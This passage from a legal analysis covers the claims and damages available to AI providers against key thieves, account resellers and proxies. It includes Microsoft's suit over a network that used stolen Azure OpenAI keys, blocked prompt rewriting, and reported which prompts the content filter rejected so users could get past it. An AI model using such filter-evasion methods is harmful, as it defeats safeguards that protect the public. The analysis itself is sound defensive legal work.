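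Unlike Google, an AI company clearly has authority to put a lock on the work at issue, its own software, but its customers do not obtain that software. If it relied instead on the copyrighted material in the answers, it would have to plead that its model gives out other people's writing in bulk. Meredith Rose of the nonprofit Public Knowledge said that Google had "talked themselves into a little bit of a corner" with a similar argument about search results. Companies defending suits over the text they trained on have even more reason to avoid this argument.

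Both judges accepted that a lock does not have to distinguish neatly between permitted and forbidden content, which helps a provider whose keys control access to everything at once. But the lock must be technical. In December 2025, Stein (2025) dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's claim in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* that OpenAI had circumvented a protection by ignoring requests in the publisher's robots.txt files. A claim based on a region rule that appears only in the terms of service would probably fail for the same reason. A filter that rejects requests from Chinese network addresses is at least a technical measure.

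### Whether a borrowed password circumvents anything

If a court accepts that Azure's software is the protected work, the provider must still show that the defendant circumvented an access control. Judges disagree about whether using a valid password without permission counts as circumvention.

In *I.M.S. Inquiry Management Systems v. Berkshire Information Systems* (2004), Berkshire logged in to a competitor's web service with a password that the competitor had issued to a customer. A federal judge in New York dismissed the competitor's DMCA claim, reasoning that Berkshire had avoided the need for permission but not the technology, because it had entered a valid password as the system required. Several other trial judges have followed this reasoning. She allowed the competitor's CFAA claim to proceed.

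A federal court in Northern California took the opposite view in *Actuate v. IBM* (2010), a case about the unauthorized distribution of passwords for business software. The statute defines circumvention to include avoiding or bypassing a measure "without the authority of the copyright owner," and the court saw no reason to exclude passwords. This reading fits the words more naturally, but it would also make many cases of casual password sharing federal copyright violations. No appeals court has settled the question for model providers.

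Microsoft tried to avoid the New York rule by alleging that the defendants did more than present stolen keys. It alleged that their software imitated genuine requests through undocumented interfaces and changed the address to which Azure would return its results. The software was also allegedly designed to stop Azure from rewriting users' prompts, and it reported which prompts the content filter had rejected so that users could learn how to get past it. These allegations would help Microsoft even if a stolen key alone were not enough. The filter allegation is weaker, because getting a forbidden picture past the filter does not bring a user any closer to the filter's code.

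In its suit against SerpApi, Google alleges that the company solved SearchGuard's challenge once and then shared the resulting pass with machines around the world. A proxy that copies one subscriber's session token to a pool of servers does much the same thing. Gonzalez Rogers did not treat Google's account of the circumvention as a reason to dismiss. But SerpApi allegedly got its pass by posing as a human visitor, whereas a subscriber who rents out a login obtained it honestly. Opening an account with somebody else's passport is closer to what Google alleges.

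### Whether the circumvention must lead to infringement

Appeals courts have also split over whether a DMCA plaintiff must connect the circumvention to copyright infringement. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a maker of garage door openers sued a company whose universal remote worked with its openers. The Federal Circuit required a reasonable relationship between the unauthorized access and a right that copyright protects. It found none because homeowners were entitled to use the software in the openers they had bought. The defendant in *Lexmark* also won, but on other grounds, and one judge wrote separately that a plaintiff should have to show that the defendant meant to enable piracy. The Ninth Circuit rejected the requirement in *MDY*, holding that subsection (a) gives copyright owners a separate right to control access.

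Engelmayer did not have to answer this question because Reddit's posts were allegedly being copied, but it could decide a case against a proxy. The proxy's customers run the provider's software without copying it, so a provider that had to prove a link to infringement would probably lose. A provider would therefore prefer to sue in California, where *MDY* is binding and *Actuate* is at least a local decision. Microsoft sued in Virginia, where neither is binding.

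A link between circumvention and copyright infringement is worth requiring because, without it, a manufacturer can use copyright law to control which refills, remotes or programs work with its product. A provider that used section 1201 against a coding tool such as OpenCode would look a lot like a printer company protecting its toner sales.

### Lies on the sign-up form

Fraud is a more natural claim against people who open accounts with false details. Under California law, the provider must prove that the defendant made a false statement, knew it was false and intended the provider to rely on it, and that the provider reasonably did so and suffered harm. A promise also counts as a false statement if the person never intended to keep it. A merchant who opens accounts for resale and agrees not to share credentials has made such a promise.

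Reliance takes the most preparation to prove. Usually no employee reads a sign-up form, so the provider has to argue that it relied on the answers through software that applies its rules. It should be able to show what the software would have done with truthful answers, and the best evidence would be a record of applications it refused because the applicant gave a Chinese address or a known reseller's name. If the form asks for a country and the software ignores the answer, the defendant can argue that the lie made no difference.

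A provider that recognizes a network but lets it keep opening accounts in order to study it can hardly claim to have been deceived by the later ones. It should record when it identified each group of accounts and base its fraud claim on accounts opened before then.

A fraudulent account does little measurable harm if the customer uses a false name but pays the full API price, since that price covers the cost of the answers. The provider has a clearer loss when a stolen card leads to a reversed charge, when trial credits pay for the usage, or when a reseller uses a flat-rate subscription so heavily that serving it costs more than the subscription price. The value of a rival model trained on the answers is harder to recover as fraud damages, because the provider would need to show how much the answers contributed to it.

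Federal courts also require a plaintiff to plead fraud in detail, including who said what and when. Against a network of 20,000 accounts, the provider would probably describe representative examples and attach a list of the others. It must then connect the lie to the defendant. An operator who buys ready-made accounts has not told the provider anything, so the claim against him depends on showing that he conspired with the seller or knowingly helped.

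A fraud claim is worth the trouble because it can bring punitive damages and avoid contractual limits on damages. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a contract cannot cap damages for willful injury. The provider also has three years from discovering the fraud to sue, a year longer than under the CFAA.

### Selling under the model's name

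Trademark law applies to what a reseller tells its customers. The provider must own a valid mark and show that the defendant used it in commerce in a way likely to confuse buyers about who made, sponsored or approved the service. In *Toyota v. Tabari* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that independent car brokers could use "Lexus" truthfully to describe the cars they helped people buy, provided they did not suggest that Toyota endorsed them. A proxy that forwards requests to Claude can make the same argument for using the name "Claude", unless it uses Anthropic's logo or calls itself an official partner.

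The provider could answer that the proxy sells an inferior product. Courts sometimes find trademark infringement when a reseller's genuine goods differ materially from what buyers expect under the brand. Someone who buys Claude from Anthropic does not expect an unknown operator to read and store the source code in every prompt. However, courts developed that rule mainly for physical goods, and a proxy that discloses the difference would have a reasonable defense.

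The claim is much stronger when the reseller substitutes another model. The differences that *What the Middleman Delivers* found in cheap services do not prove substitution, since a service might instead shorten prompts or change settings. A provider can test for substitution better than outside researchers can, by sending a unique phrase through the reseller and searching its own records for it. The provider should also check with any cloud company that runs the model. If the phrase never arrived and the reseller still returned an answer labeled "Claude," the answer came from somewhere else.

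A reseller that substitutes a cheap model for Claude is not evading Anthropic's access controls on those requests. Suing it protects buyers and the brand, but does little to control who uses the real model. In *Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023), the Supreme Court also held that American trademark law covers only uses of a mark in commerce within the United States. It may not reach a Taobao listing that sells to Chinese buyers in yuan, in which case Anthropic would need Chinese trademark rights to sue.

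Azure marks the images it generates with metadata that names Microsoft, and Microsoft argued in its trademark claim that abusive images carrying this label would mislead people into thinking it approved of them. The defendants could reply that the label was accurate, because Microsoft's service did make the images. Microsoft also alleged that the defendants' system could remove the label, which weakens the theory for any image that lost it. A dilution claim does not require confusion, but the mark must be famous among the general public. In the OpenAI case, Ziff Davis lost part of its dilution claim because it had not adequately alleged that some of its marks were famous, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*. Microsoft's name is easily famous enough, but an AI company would need evidence of fame for each product name.

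### Harm to the servers

Courts have applied trespass to chattels to computers since the 1990s. California's rule comes from *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, sent six rounds of critical emails to as many as 35,000 Intel workers. Intel complained about the time its staff spent reading and discussing them. The California Supreme Court ruled for Hamidi, four to three, because his messages had not damaged Intel's computers or impaired how they worked.

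Unwanted use of a model is not enough for a trespass claim in California. The provider also needs evidence that the traffic slowed its service, displaced paying customers or forced it to add servers. The nearest precedent for a stolen key is *Thrifty-Tel v. Bezenek* (1996), in which teenagers used a computer to hunt for a telephone company's access codes and tied up lines that customers needed. A distillation campaign might also tie up capacity that customers need if computing capacity is short. But even 3 million exchanges a day could be a small share of a large provider's traffic, and a distiller that pays for its usage will argue that it bought the capacity.

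Microsoft pleaded its trespass claim under Virginia law, which may be more generous to plaintiffs. In *America Online v. LCGM* (1998), a federal judge in Virginia held a bulk emailer liable for burdening AOL's equipment and harming its goodwill. Microsoft similarly alleges losses of time, money and goodwill, and a burden on its computers.

Trespass has an advantage over other state-law claims because it concerns the machines rather than copying. Engelmayer held that copyright law preempted Reddit's claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition because both were really about copying posts. He let a conspiracy claim proceed because the defendants' alleged agreement to circumvent SearchGuard went beyond copying. A provider that adds unjust enrichment to a suit over distilled answers would likely face the same preemption objection.

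In its count for interference with contract, Microsoft alleged that the thieves drained its customers' balances and made it harder for the parties to perform their agreements. But Virginia's usual test requires a breach or a termination, and a customer whose key was stolen may have neither breached nor terminated its agreement.

### Racketeering

The Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO) lets a business injured by organized crime recover three times its damages plus legal fees. The plaintiff must show that the defendants ran an enterprise through a pattern of listed crimes. Ordinary CFAA violations are not on the list, so Microsoft relied on wire fraud and on access device fraud, which covers the use of stolen account credentials. In *Bridge v. Phoenix Bond* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff suing over mail fraud need not have relied on the lie. The same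 reasoning should apply to wire fraud, and that would help a provider when the thief deceived its customer.

A pattern of racketeering must continue over time or threaten to continue. The Supreme Court has held that crimes spread over a few weeks or months, with no threat of more, are not enough. Microsoft's most specific allegations cover July to September 2024, so it also alleged that the defendants stopped only because it had replaced the stolen keys, and that they would resume if they obtained more.

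Proving a RICO enterprise may be just as difficult. Microsoft alleged that its defendants shared tools, funding and infrastructure, and that at least two of them knew each other. The divided trade that Qian described looks more like an ordinary market than an organization. In the Ninth Circuit, a private plaintiff also cannot get an injunction under RICO, though an injunction is usually the remedy a provider wants most.

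### Ranking the claims for each pattern

The ranking below covers only the supporting claims, and assumes a suit in California.

| Pattern | First choice | Second choice | Weak or unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen keys | DMCA, especially against toolmakers | Trespass, if the traffic strained the service | RICO, unless the group is organized and lasting |
| Pooled or shared accounts | Fraud, if someone opened the accounts to resell them | Trademark, if the seller poses as official | DMCA, since the password is genuine |
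| False account details | Fraud | DMCA, if the user defeated an identity check | Trespass, if the user paid for the usage |
| Wrapper without the usage policy | Trademark, if the app implies endorsement | Fraud, if the developer lied about the app to get access | DMCA and trespass |
| Tool on the user's own account | DMCA's ban on tools, if the tool evades a technical block | Trademark, if the tool uses the provider's branding | RICO and trespass |

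A DMCA claim ranks first for stolen keys, mainly because of its damages and reach. It could fail if the judge finds that a key does not give access to a copyrighted work. To prove fraud over pooled accounts, the provider needs evidence of what the subscriber intended at sign-up. A subscriber who started sharing a login months later broke a promise but probably did not commit fraud.

The first choice in the last row comes from *MDY*, where players also ran a forbidden program on their own computers with their own accounts. But the court relied on the game being copyrighted, and a model provider has no such game. A judge might also doubt that a coding tool is mainly designed to evade a block if most of its code does something else.

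A provider should not rely on any of these claims alone in a lawsuit. Google's complaint against SerpApi relied on the DMCA, and the exchange of evidence was still on hold in November, nearly a year after Google sued (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*). Including a solid contract or CFAA claim in the same complaint would give the provider a better chance of getting the proxy's records while the judge considers the harder questions.

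## Proving loss and counting damages

A reseller can take a million dollars' worth of answers from a model without causing the provider any "loss" as the CFAA uses the word. To sue under the CFAA, the provider must first show enough loss of the right kind, and a court decides how much to award only after that. The provider may be able to recover the money another way.

### What counts as loss

The U.S. Code defines loss as "any reasonable cost to any victim." Loss includes the cost of responding to an offense, such as assessing the damage and restoring data or systems. It also includes lost revenue and similar harm, but only if the provider suffered it "because of interruption of service." Most proxies don't interrupt service, so the provider usually has to reach the $5,000 threshold with response costs alone, incurred within a single year.

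The threshold covers loss to "1 or more persons," so after a key theft, a provider could argue that its customers' cleanup costs count along with its own.

In *Van Buren*, Justice Barrett wrote that the CFAA's definitions of damage and loss "focus on technological harms," such as corrupted files, in a passage quoted in Cooley's *US Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2021). She was explaining why the statute does not cover the misuse of information, and loss was not in dispute, but lower courts have followed the remark. In *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* (2024), a federal judge in San Francisco refused to count as loss the time X's staff spent investigating a nonprofit that had used a borrowed login to collect data about posts. Those data were on another company's servers, so a model provider could distinguish the case, but defendants are likely to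 cite it.

### Ryanair's $5,000 verdict

Ryanair has long objected to travel websites that resell its flights without permission. It built a program called Shield to block their bots, sent letters demanding that they stop, and in 2020 sued Booking.com and four related companies in Delaware. Booking.com got its Ryanair tickets through a contractor, Etraveli, which had to log in to an account on Ryanair's site to pay.

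Judge William Bryson ruled before trial that anyone could use the public pages, but entering the payment page after receiving a letter could violate the CFAA. He dismissed the claim under subsection (a)(2) because the payment page contained only what the user had typed, so nobody obtained information from it. A model provider would not have that problem, since every successful request returns an answer.

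When the case reached the jury in July 2024, Booking.com was the only defendant left. The jury found that it had induced Etraveli to enter the login area without authorization, had intended to defraud Ryanair, and had caused damage. It awarded exactly $5,000. Holland & Knight (2024) described the case as apparently the first civil CFAA claim decided by a jury. In *Court Overturns a Bad Jury Verdict Against Scraping*, McCarthy (2025) objected that nobody's real damages would match the statutory minimum to the cent, and he blamed a confusing jury instruction.

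Judge Bryson set the verdict aside in *Ryanair DAC v. Booking.com B.V* (2025). Ryanair had claimed about $177,000 for the year from March 2022. For most of that sum, it estimated what the customers of all travel websites had cost it and assigned Booking.com 2.8%, its share of those bookings. Bryson found evidence for less than half of the $5,000 minimum.

| Cost | Ryanair claimed | Judge allowed | Reason |
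|---|---|---|---|
| Online identity checks | $9,912 | $0 | Ryanair charged customers a fee that covered them |
| Customer service staff | $112,000 | $0 | No evidence of how much time went to problems caused by false data |
| Running Shield | $5,361.67 | At most $2,457.72 | No cost records for the first half of the year |
| Fees to Navitaire, its booking system | $49,234 | $0 | Ryanair paid the same fee however a customer booked |

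The Navitaire ruling matters most to model providers. Bryson compared the fee to the cost of a free snack, which Ryanair would pay for any passenger. By the same reasoning, the computing cost of answering a reseller's requests is probably not CFAA loss, because the provider would pay it for any customer. Bryson left open the possibility of an exception if bot traffic materially raised the cost of the servers.

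The Shield figure failed because the program's administrator did not know what the program had cost from March through August 2022. Ryanair proposed filling the gap with the next year's costs, but Booking.com's sales had grown in the meantime, and Bryson called the projection speculative. Even a full-year projection would have come to only $4,849.64.

The fraud count also failed because Ryanair had not shown that using the login area was worth $5,000 to Booking.com, whose flights director testified that Booking.com lost money on every Ryanair ticket. A model provider could prove the value of the use more easily because it publishes per-token prices.

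Other parts of the ruling help plaintiffs. Bryson accepted that false email addresses and card details impaired the integrity of Ryanair's data. That impairment is "damage" under the statute, which sets no minimum amount for it. A provider could make the same argument about thousands of accounts opened under invented names, and count the cost of finding and removing them as loss. Bryson also let the jury connect Booking.com to more than 5,000 failed payment attempts because the account that made them had once used the same network address as a Booking.com booking. He applied the CFAA to a dispute between an Irish and a Dutch company because Ryanair's website sold millions of flights to American customers.

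Ryanair's appeal reached the Third Circuit in March 2025. Booking.com asked the court to rule that it had never violated the CFAA, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Ryanair DAC v. Booking.com* (2025). That August the companies agreed that Booking.com could resell Ryanair's tickets, and Ryanair said the deal ended all open litigation (Humphries, *Ryanair and Booking.com reach tickets deal after long legal dispute*). Travel Extra reported that they dropped the appeal. No appeals court reviewed Bryson's accounting, so it does not bind other judges, but defendants can use it as a detailed model for attacking a claim of loss.

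### How Facebook's award shrank

Facebook had less trouble with the threshold in its case against Power Ventures. The Ninth Circuit accepted that Facebook's employees had spent many hours, worth more than $5,000, investigating and responding to Power's actions, but the final award was modest.

In 2013 Judge Lucy Koh awarded Facebook $3,031,350, or $50 for each of 60,627 messages, under the federal law on commercial email. The Ninth Circuit held in 2016 that the messages did not violate that law, and it limited the remaining damages to the period after Facebook's letter. The next year Koh awarded $79,640.50, less than 3% of the original sum. The first award was large because it applied statutory damages to each message. The DMCA also allows statutory damages, which helps explain the appeal of the DMCA claims in Microsoft's suit.

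### A hypothetical reseller

Suppose, using invented figures, that a reseller pools 500 subscriptions that cost $200 a month each. The monthly use on each would cost $2,000 at pay-per-use prices. The reseller pays the provider $100,000 a month for use priced at $1 million, a gap of $900,000. The provider's staff also spend 60 hours investigating, at $150 an hour, which costs $9,000.

| Sum | CFAA loss | Contract damages |
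|---|---|---|
| $9,000 of staff time, if all of it responded to the intrusion | Yes, which passes the $5,000 threshold | Probably, if the provider can show the breach caused the expense |
| $6,000 of that time, if it was routine monitoring | No | No, because the provider would have spent it anyway |
| The $900,000 monthly gap | No, unless the traffic interrupted the service | Perhaps part of it |

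If only $3,000 of loss is tied to the intrusion, the CFAA claim fails, even though the reseller may have gained far more. The provider could look for another $2,000 of response costs in the same year, such as an outside investigator's bill. It could also rely on California's section 502, which requires no minimum loss and lets a court award attorney's fees.

The purpose of the work matters as well as the hours. Bryson's jury instructions counted the cost of finding out how an intruder got in, but not the cost of finding out how the intruder profited. Time spent tracing the shared logins should therefore qualify, but time spent working out which laboratory bought the answers, or what its model learned from them, might not.

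Timing could also defeat the claim. If the 500 subscribers opened their accounts honestly and then rented out their logins, the access may have become unauthorized only when the provider sent its ban notice. Under *Power Ventures*, hours spent responding before then probably don't count. At $150 an hour, the provider needs 34 hours of response work after the notice to pass $5,000. Stolen keys don't raise this problem, because the access was unauthorized from the start.

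A provider that meets the loss threshold can try to recover more than its response costs. In *Creative Computing v. Getloaded.com* (2004), the Ninth Circuit held that "economic damages" under the CFAA include lost business and goodwill. The provider could use that ruling to claim some of the $900,000. The reseller would answer that *Van Buren* now limits the whole civil remedy to technological harm, and a court might well agree.

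### What a broken contract is worth

California law compensates the victim of a breach for the harm the breach caused or was likely to cause. The $900,000 gap, which the provider would naturally claim first, overstates its lost sales because it assumes that the reseller's customers would have paid full price. Many of them bought from a reseller because they would not, and Anthropic lost no sale to customers it refuses to serve, such as the programmer in Shanghai.

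The cost of serving the traffic is a smaller figure but easier to defend. If the 500 subscriptions used $300,000 of computing a month and brought in $100,000, the provider would have been $200,000 a month better off without them. It might claim more by showing that it turned away paying customers because the pool was using its capacity. The provider can also argue for the fair value of the access, as X did when it claimed the fees that Bright Data's customers would otherwise have paid.

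**Liability caps.** Business agreements often limit what each side can recover from the other, commonly to the fees paid in the previous year. A provider that wrote this limit to protect itself may find that it also protects a reseller. If such a cap applied to the hypothetical reseller after three months, the provider could recover at most $300,000 against a gap of $2.7 million. *New England Country Foods*, the California decision that bars caps on damages for willful injury, does not remove a cap from an ordinary breach of contract, so the provider would have to prove fraud or another independent wrong to escape the cap. A provider can avoid the problem by excluding unpaid use and breaches of the access rules from the cap.

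A contract can also set the damages for a breach in advance, which lawyers call liquidated damages. Since November 2024, X's terms have set damages of $15,000 for every million posts that someone collects in a day without permission. Under section 1671 of California's Civil Code, a business that wants to avoid such a clause must show that it was unreasonable when the parties made the contract. The California Supreme Court explained in *Ridgley v. Topa Thrift & Loan* (1998) that a sum with no reasonable relationship to the harm the parties could have expected is an unenforceable penalty.

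Consumers get more protection, because a fixed sum for damages in a contract for personal or household services is void unless the actual damage would be impracticable or extremely difficult to calculate. A provider whose logs record every token will struggle to show that. A $10,000 charge against a couple for sharing a login would almost certainly fail.

The safer clause bills resold use at the published pay-per-use price. The charge rises with use, and the provider can describe it as a price for a service rather than a punishment. It would bill the hypothetical reseller the full $900,000 a month, without any argument over what the customers would have paid. The reseller could still argue that the clause is really a penalty, particularly if the computing cost far less than that price.

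### Royalties for a trade secret

The DTSA allows more generous damages if a provider proves that a distiller took a trade secret. The provider can recover its actual loss plus any gain to the defendant not already counted in that loss, or it can instead ask for a reasonable royalty, the fee that a willing owner and a willing user would have agreed on. If the defendant acted willfully and maliciously, the court can add up to twice the damages awarded.

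A royalty seems to suit a provider whose secret remains in use and whose lost sales are hard to identify. But a provider that has never licensed its hidden reasoning has no past deals on which to base a royalty, and it may have told the court that it would not license the reasoning at any price. California's trade secret law allows a royalty only when neither the owner's loss nor the defendant's gain can be proved. Even then, the owner may not get one. The software company Ajaxo won a jury verdict against the broker E*Trade, but the courts awarded it no royalty.

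The largest sums come from a different measure, the development costs the defendant avoided. In *Epic Systems v. Tata Consultancy Services* (2020), a contractor got a login to Epic's customer website by posing as a customer's employee, and Tata's staff used it to download confidential documents. The Seventh Circuit upheld $140 million for the benefit Tata gained. But in *Syntel v. TriZetto* (2023), the Second Circuit threw out about $285 million in avoided costs under the DTSA, because the secrets had kept their value and an injunction already barred Syntel from using them.

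The disagreement between *Epic* and *Syntel* would matter in a distillation case, because a laboratory may save a great deal by distilling a provider's model while the model remains as valuable as before. Under *Epic*, the provider could base its claim on its own development budget, but under *Syntel* it would have to show what it lost through the distillation.

### Records to keep from the first day

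Ryanair lost largely because it had not recorded costs in a form that separated Booking.com from everyone else. Its technology chief had "no idea" what share of customer complaints concerned Booking.com. A provider should start these records as soon as it suspects a network:

- A time log with each employee's name, date, hours, pay rate and task, and the operator the work concerned. Routine monitoring needs a separate code.
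- Invoices for investigators, identity checks and blocking tools, covering every month of the year the provider will rely on.
- Refunds, reversed card charges and trial credits, with a note of who finally bore each cost.
- Usage for each account, including the model, the number of tokens, the published price on that day, the fees received and the cost of serving the requests.
- Any slowdown or outage, with evidence that the network's traffic caused it and a count of the customers it affected.
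- The normal level of spending before the network appeared, so that the provider can prove the increase.
- The date and time of the ban notice, marked in all of these records.

Employees should log their time as they work, because estimates that a company prepares after deciding to sue are easy to attack. The sum in dispute may be small, as it was for Ryanair, which fell only $2,542.28 short of the required loss.

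## Getting court orders that work, including against defendants abroad

The operator of a proxy may use an alias, live in another country and never answer a lawsuit. An American judge can do little to such a person directly, but can give orders to the companies that provide the domains and servers the operator needs. Microsoft's lawsuits against online crime rely on such orders, including the suit it filed in December 2024 against the network that used stolen keys to its Azure OpenAI service.

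### The suit over the Azure keys

In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that someone was using its customers' API keys to make images that its rules forbid. Microsoft alleges in its amended complaint that the thieves took keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Users of the network requested images through a simple form in a program called de3u, which sent each request to a shared reverse proxy. The proxy passed the request to Azure with a stolen key through a Cloudflare tunnel, which keeps a server's address private. The proxy then saved the finished image on an Amazon server in Virginia and logged the user's prompt.

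By the time Microsoft sued, it had already replaced the stolen keys, so the lawsuit was aimed at the people and their tools.

On December 19, 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people accused of running a network that abused its Azure service. It filed the case in the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia, where it stayed under seal until January 10, 2025, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). By then the judge had signed a temporary order that let Microsoft take over a domain the network used and redirect its traffic to Microsoft's servers for analysis. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reports that Microsoft also won early access to evidence and an order to preserve records held by the network's hosts.

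teiss' *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform* gives the domain as aitism.net. Microsoft's amended complaint uses that spelling in some places and "atism.net" in others, including the passage that asks for a permanent order. A registry acts on the exact letters in the order, so a lawyer should check every domain before the judge signs.

The day after the court unsealed the case, Microsoft's lawyers received an email accusing a person called "drago" of selling Azure access. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* reports that members of the network blamed one another in their chat channels, and that some posted the lawyers' personal details and photographs. Another message pointed to a Discord server that offered Azure access for over $100 and complained that the people Microsoft was suing "don't even sell anything," according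 to CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme*. Rivals have reasons to shift the blame, but lawyers can use their tips to decide whose records to demand.

On February 27, 2025, Microsoft proposed an amended complaint that named four people, one each in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft accuses the defendant in Iran of controlling de3u, and the defendants in the United Kingdom and Vietnam of running versions of the proxy with stolen credentials. The Hong Kong defendant allegedly adapted the proxy for Google's cloud. Microsoft left that defendant out of its CFAA count and relied on the counts about tools and racketeering. It also sued an unnamed person in Austria and seven unnamed users, and acknowledged that three of the users did not appear to have made forbidden images.

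Microsoft had also traced a person in Illinois whom it linked to the original reverse proxy software. It dropped its claims against that person "to avoid potential entanglements" if a criminal case followed. A defendant who faces both civil and criminal cases can refuse to testify in the civil one, and judges often pause the civil case so that its exchange of evidence doesn't interfere with the prosecution. But the decision removed a defendant whom an American court could easily have reached. Although the dismissal was without prejudice, the CFAA's two-year deadline kept running. Unless that person agreed to extend it, a CFAA claim over the 2024 key thefts has probably expired.

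Microsoft said in February 2025 that it was preparing criminal referrals in the United States and abroad, but it has announced no final judgment, arrest or conviction since. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases that runs to June 2026, mentions arrests or prison sentences in some other cases but only the seizure in this one. Microsoft says the order cut off the group's revenue, but it has given no figures and has not said whether the service came back. The wider trade continued, since Kirk was still finding working API keys in stolen data in 2026.

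### Suing someone who has no name yet

Federal courts let a plaintiff sue a "John Doe" if it can describe a real person and show that evidence from others will probably reveal who that person is. Normally neither side can demand evidence until the two have met to plan the case. The plaintiff can't meet an unknown defendant, so it asks the judge for early subpoenas and explains why it needs them.

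The best subpoena targets for identifying an operator are the companies that took its money, such as the domain registrar, the hosting company and the payment processor. An operator can easily invent a name, but a working payment method usually leads to a person. Subpoenas to email and chat services are less useful because the Stored Communications Act bars those companies from giving a private litigant the contents of users' messages. Discord, for example, could supply account records and login addresses but not the messages themselves.

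A provider also needs to save its own records early. Microsoft's amended complaint describes a system that stores Azure prompts and outputs for up to 30 days. Under a similar policy, most evidence from July would be gone before a December lawsuit unless somebody had copied it.

The provider should also identify its defendants before the deadline for suing. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question do not treat replacing "Doe" with a name as correcting a mistake, so the claim against the newly named person may be too late even if the provider filed the original complaint on time.

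### Temporary orders without notice

An operator who hears about a lawsuit can move his domain and wipe his server within minutes. To prevent this, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order under Rule 65(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure before the defendant knows about the case. The plaintiff must swear to specific facts showing that irreparable harm will happen before the other side can be heard, and its lawyer must explain why notice should wait. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for good cause. In an earlier Microsoft case, the same court, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, issued a sealed *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause re Preliminary Injunction* (2020) that imposed a temporary ban and required the defendants to explain why a longer one should not follow.

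A ban notice strengthens many CFAA claims, but it undercuts a later request to proceed in secret. A provider that has already told an operator by name to stay out can hardly argue that he must not be alerted. If the operator used stolen keys, the provider doesn't need to send a notice and can go straight to court under seal. If he used pooled or rented accounts, the claim may depend on the notice, and the provider should expect him to have moved before any order arrives.

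A judge who hears only one side can also make serious mistakes. In 2014 Microsoft persuaded a Nevada court to give it control of the domains of No-IP, a service that gives changing network addresses a fixed name, because criminals were using some of them. The takeover disconnected millions of innocent users, according to No-IP's owner, and Microsoft returned the domains within days. The same risk arose in the Azure case. The defendants distributed de3u through a page on rentry.org, a public site where anyone can post text, and seizing the whole domain would have taken down unrelated people's pages.

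After a proxy's domain is redirected to the provider's servers, customers' software will keep sending requests to it, and those requests may contain source code or other confidential material. If the programmer in Shanghai were a customer, the provider could receive her employer's code. A careful provider would ask the judge to limit what data it may keep and for how long.

### Jurisdiction through American infrastructure

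A court also needs personal jurisdiction, which is power over the particular defendant. Judges usually ask whether the defendant deliberately directed activity at the state where the court sits. Microsoft pointed to the defendants' use of .org and .net addresses, because the registries for both are in Reston, Virginia. It also pointed to the images saved to the Amazon server in Virginia.

The registry argument is weak by itself because it would let Virginia's courts judge the owner of any .net address in the world. The defendants also did not own the rentry.org domain. The server is better evidence, since Microsoft alleges that the defendants deliberately set up their software to store images on it.

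Microsoft's fallback was Rule 4(k)(2), which lets a court hearing a federal claim count the defendant's contacts with the whole country if no state's courts could hear a case against the defendant. Microsoft cited the defendants' use of Microsoft's own servers and of Amazon, Cloudflare and the two registries. The Ninth Circuit accepted a similar argument in *Will Co. v. Lee* (2022), a copyright suit against the operators of a video site who lived in Hong Kong and Canada. They had chosen a host in Utah and paid for a service that made the site load faster in North America, which helped show that they were targeting American viewers. In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment limits federal courts' reach less strictly than the Fourteenth limits state courts'. That may make Rule 4(k)(2) easier to use, although the Court did not say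 how far federal courts' reach extends.

A model provider has an advantage in establishing jurisdiction because its own servers receive every request. But those servers may be in several countries, so the provider should find out where the defendant's requests went. If the defendant opened the accounts himself, rather than using stolen keys, the provider can also rely on any clause in its terms in which the customer agreed to a particular court.

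### Serving papers by email

The plaintiff must formally deliver the lawsuit to the defendant, which lawyers call service. For defendants abroad, Rule 4(f)(3) lets the judge approve any method that no international agreement prohibits, and the Ninth Circuit approved serving an offshore gambling company by email in *Rio Properties v. Rio International Interlink* (2002). Many countries, including China, belong to the Hague Service Convention, under which papers go through official channels, and this can take months. The convention does not apply when the plaintiff doesn't know the defendant's address. When it does apply, judges disagree about whether they can authorize email to a defendant in China, which objects to service by post.

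Microsoft usually notifies defendants by emailing the addresses they gave their domain and hosting companies and by posting the court papers on a public website. On its *Amadey StealC* page, from a 2026 suit over malware, Microsoft warns the unnamed defendants that the court may enter a default judgment if they do not respond. In the Azure case, Microsoft could easily prove notice because members of the network discussed the lawsuit and wrote to its lawyers.

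Most defendants in these cases never respond. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order* (2021) gave Microsoft a default judgment and a permanent injunction against two people it still knew only as John Does, in a suit filed in 2019. But some defendants do appear. In Google's suit over a botnet, a network of infected computers, a judge in New York canceled the default against two named Russians after they argued that Google had not served them and that the court lacked jurisdiction. She later entered a default judgment against them anyway, as SDNY Blog reports. A provider should therefore prepare its evidence on service and jurisdiction as though somebody will challenge it.

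### Orders to registries, hosts and payment firms

An injunction normally binds the defendant, its agents and anyone who knows of the order and actively works with the defendant. A registry that merely keeps a domain running might not be bound. In *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), the Seventh Circuit refused to enforce an injunction against a website that had simply left a defendant's posts online.

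Microsoft gets around this with the All Writs Act, which lets federal courts issue orders needed to make their other orders effective. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *[Proposed] Order for Default Judgment and Permanent Injunction*, which Judge Engelmayer signed in August 2024, shows how detailed such an order can be. It is from Microsoft's suit against three defendants in Vietnam who sold fake accounts, whom Microsoft calls Storm-1152.

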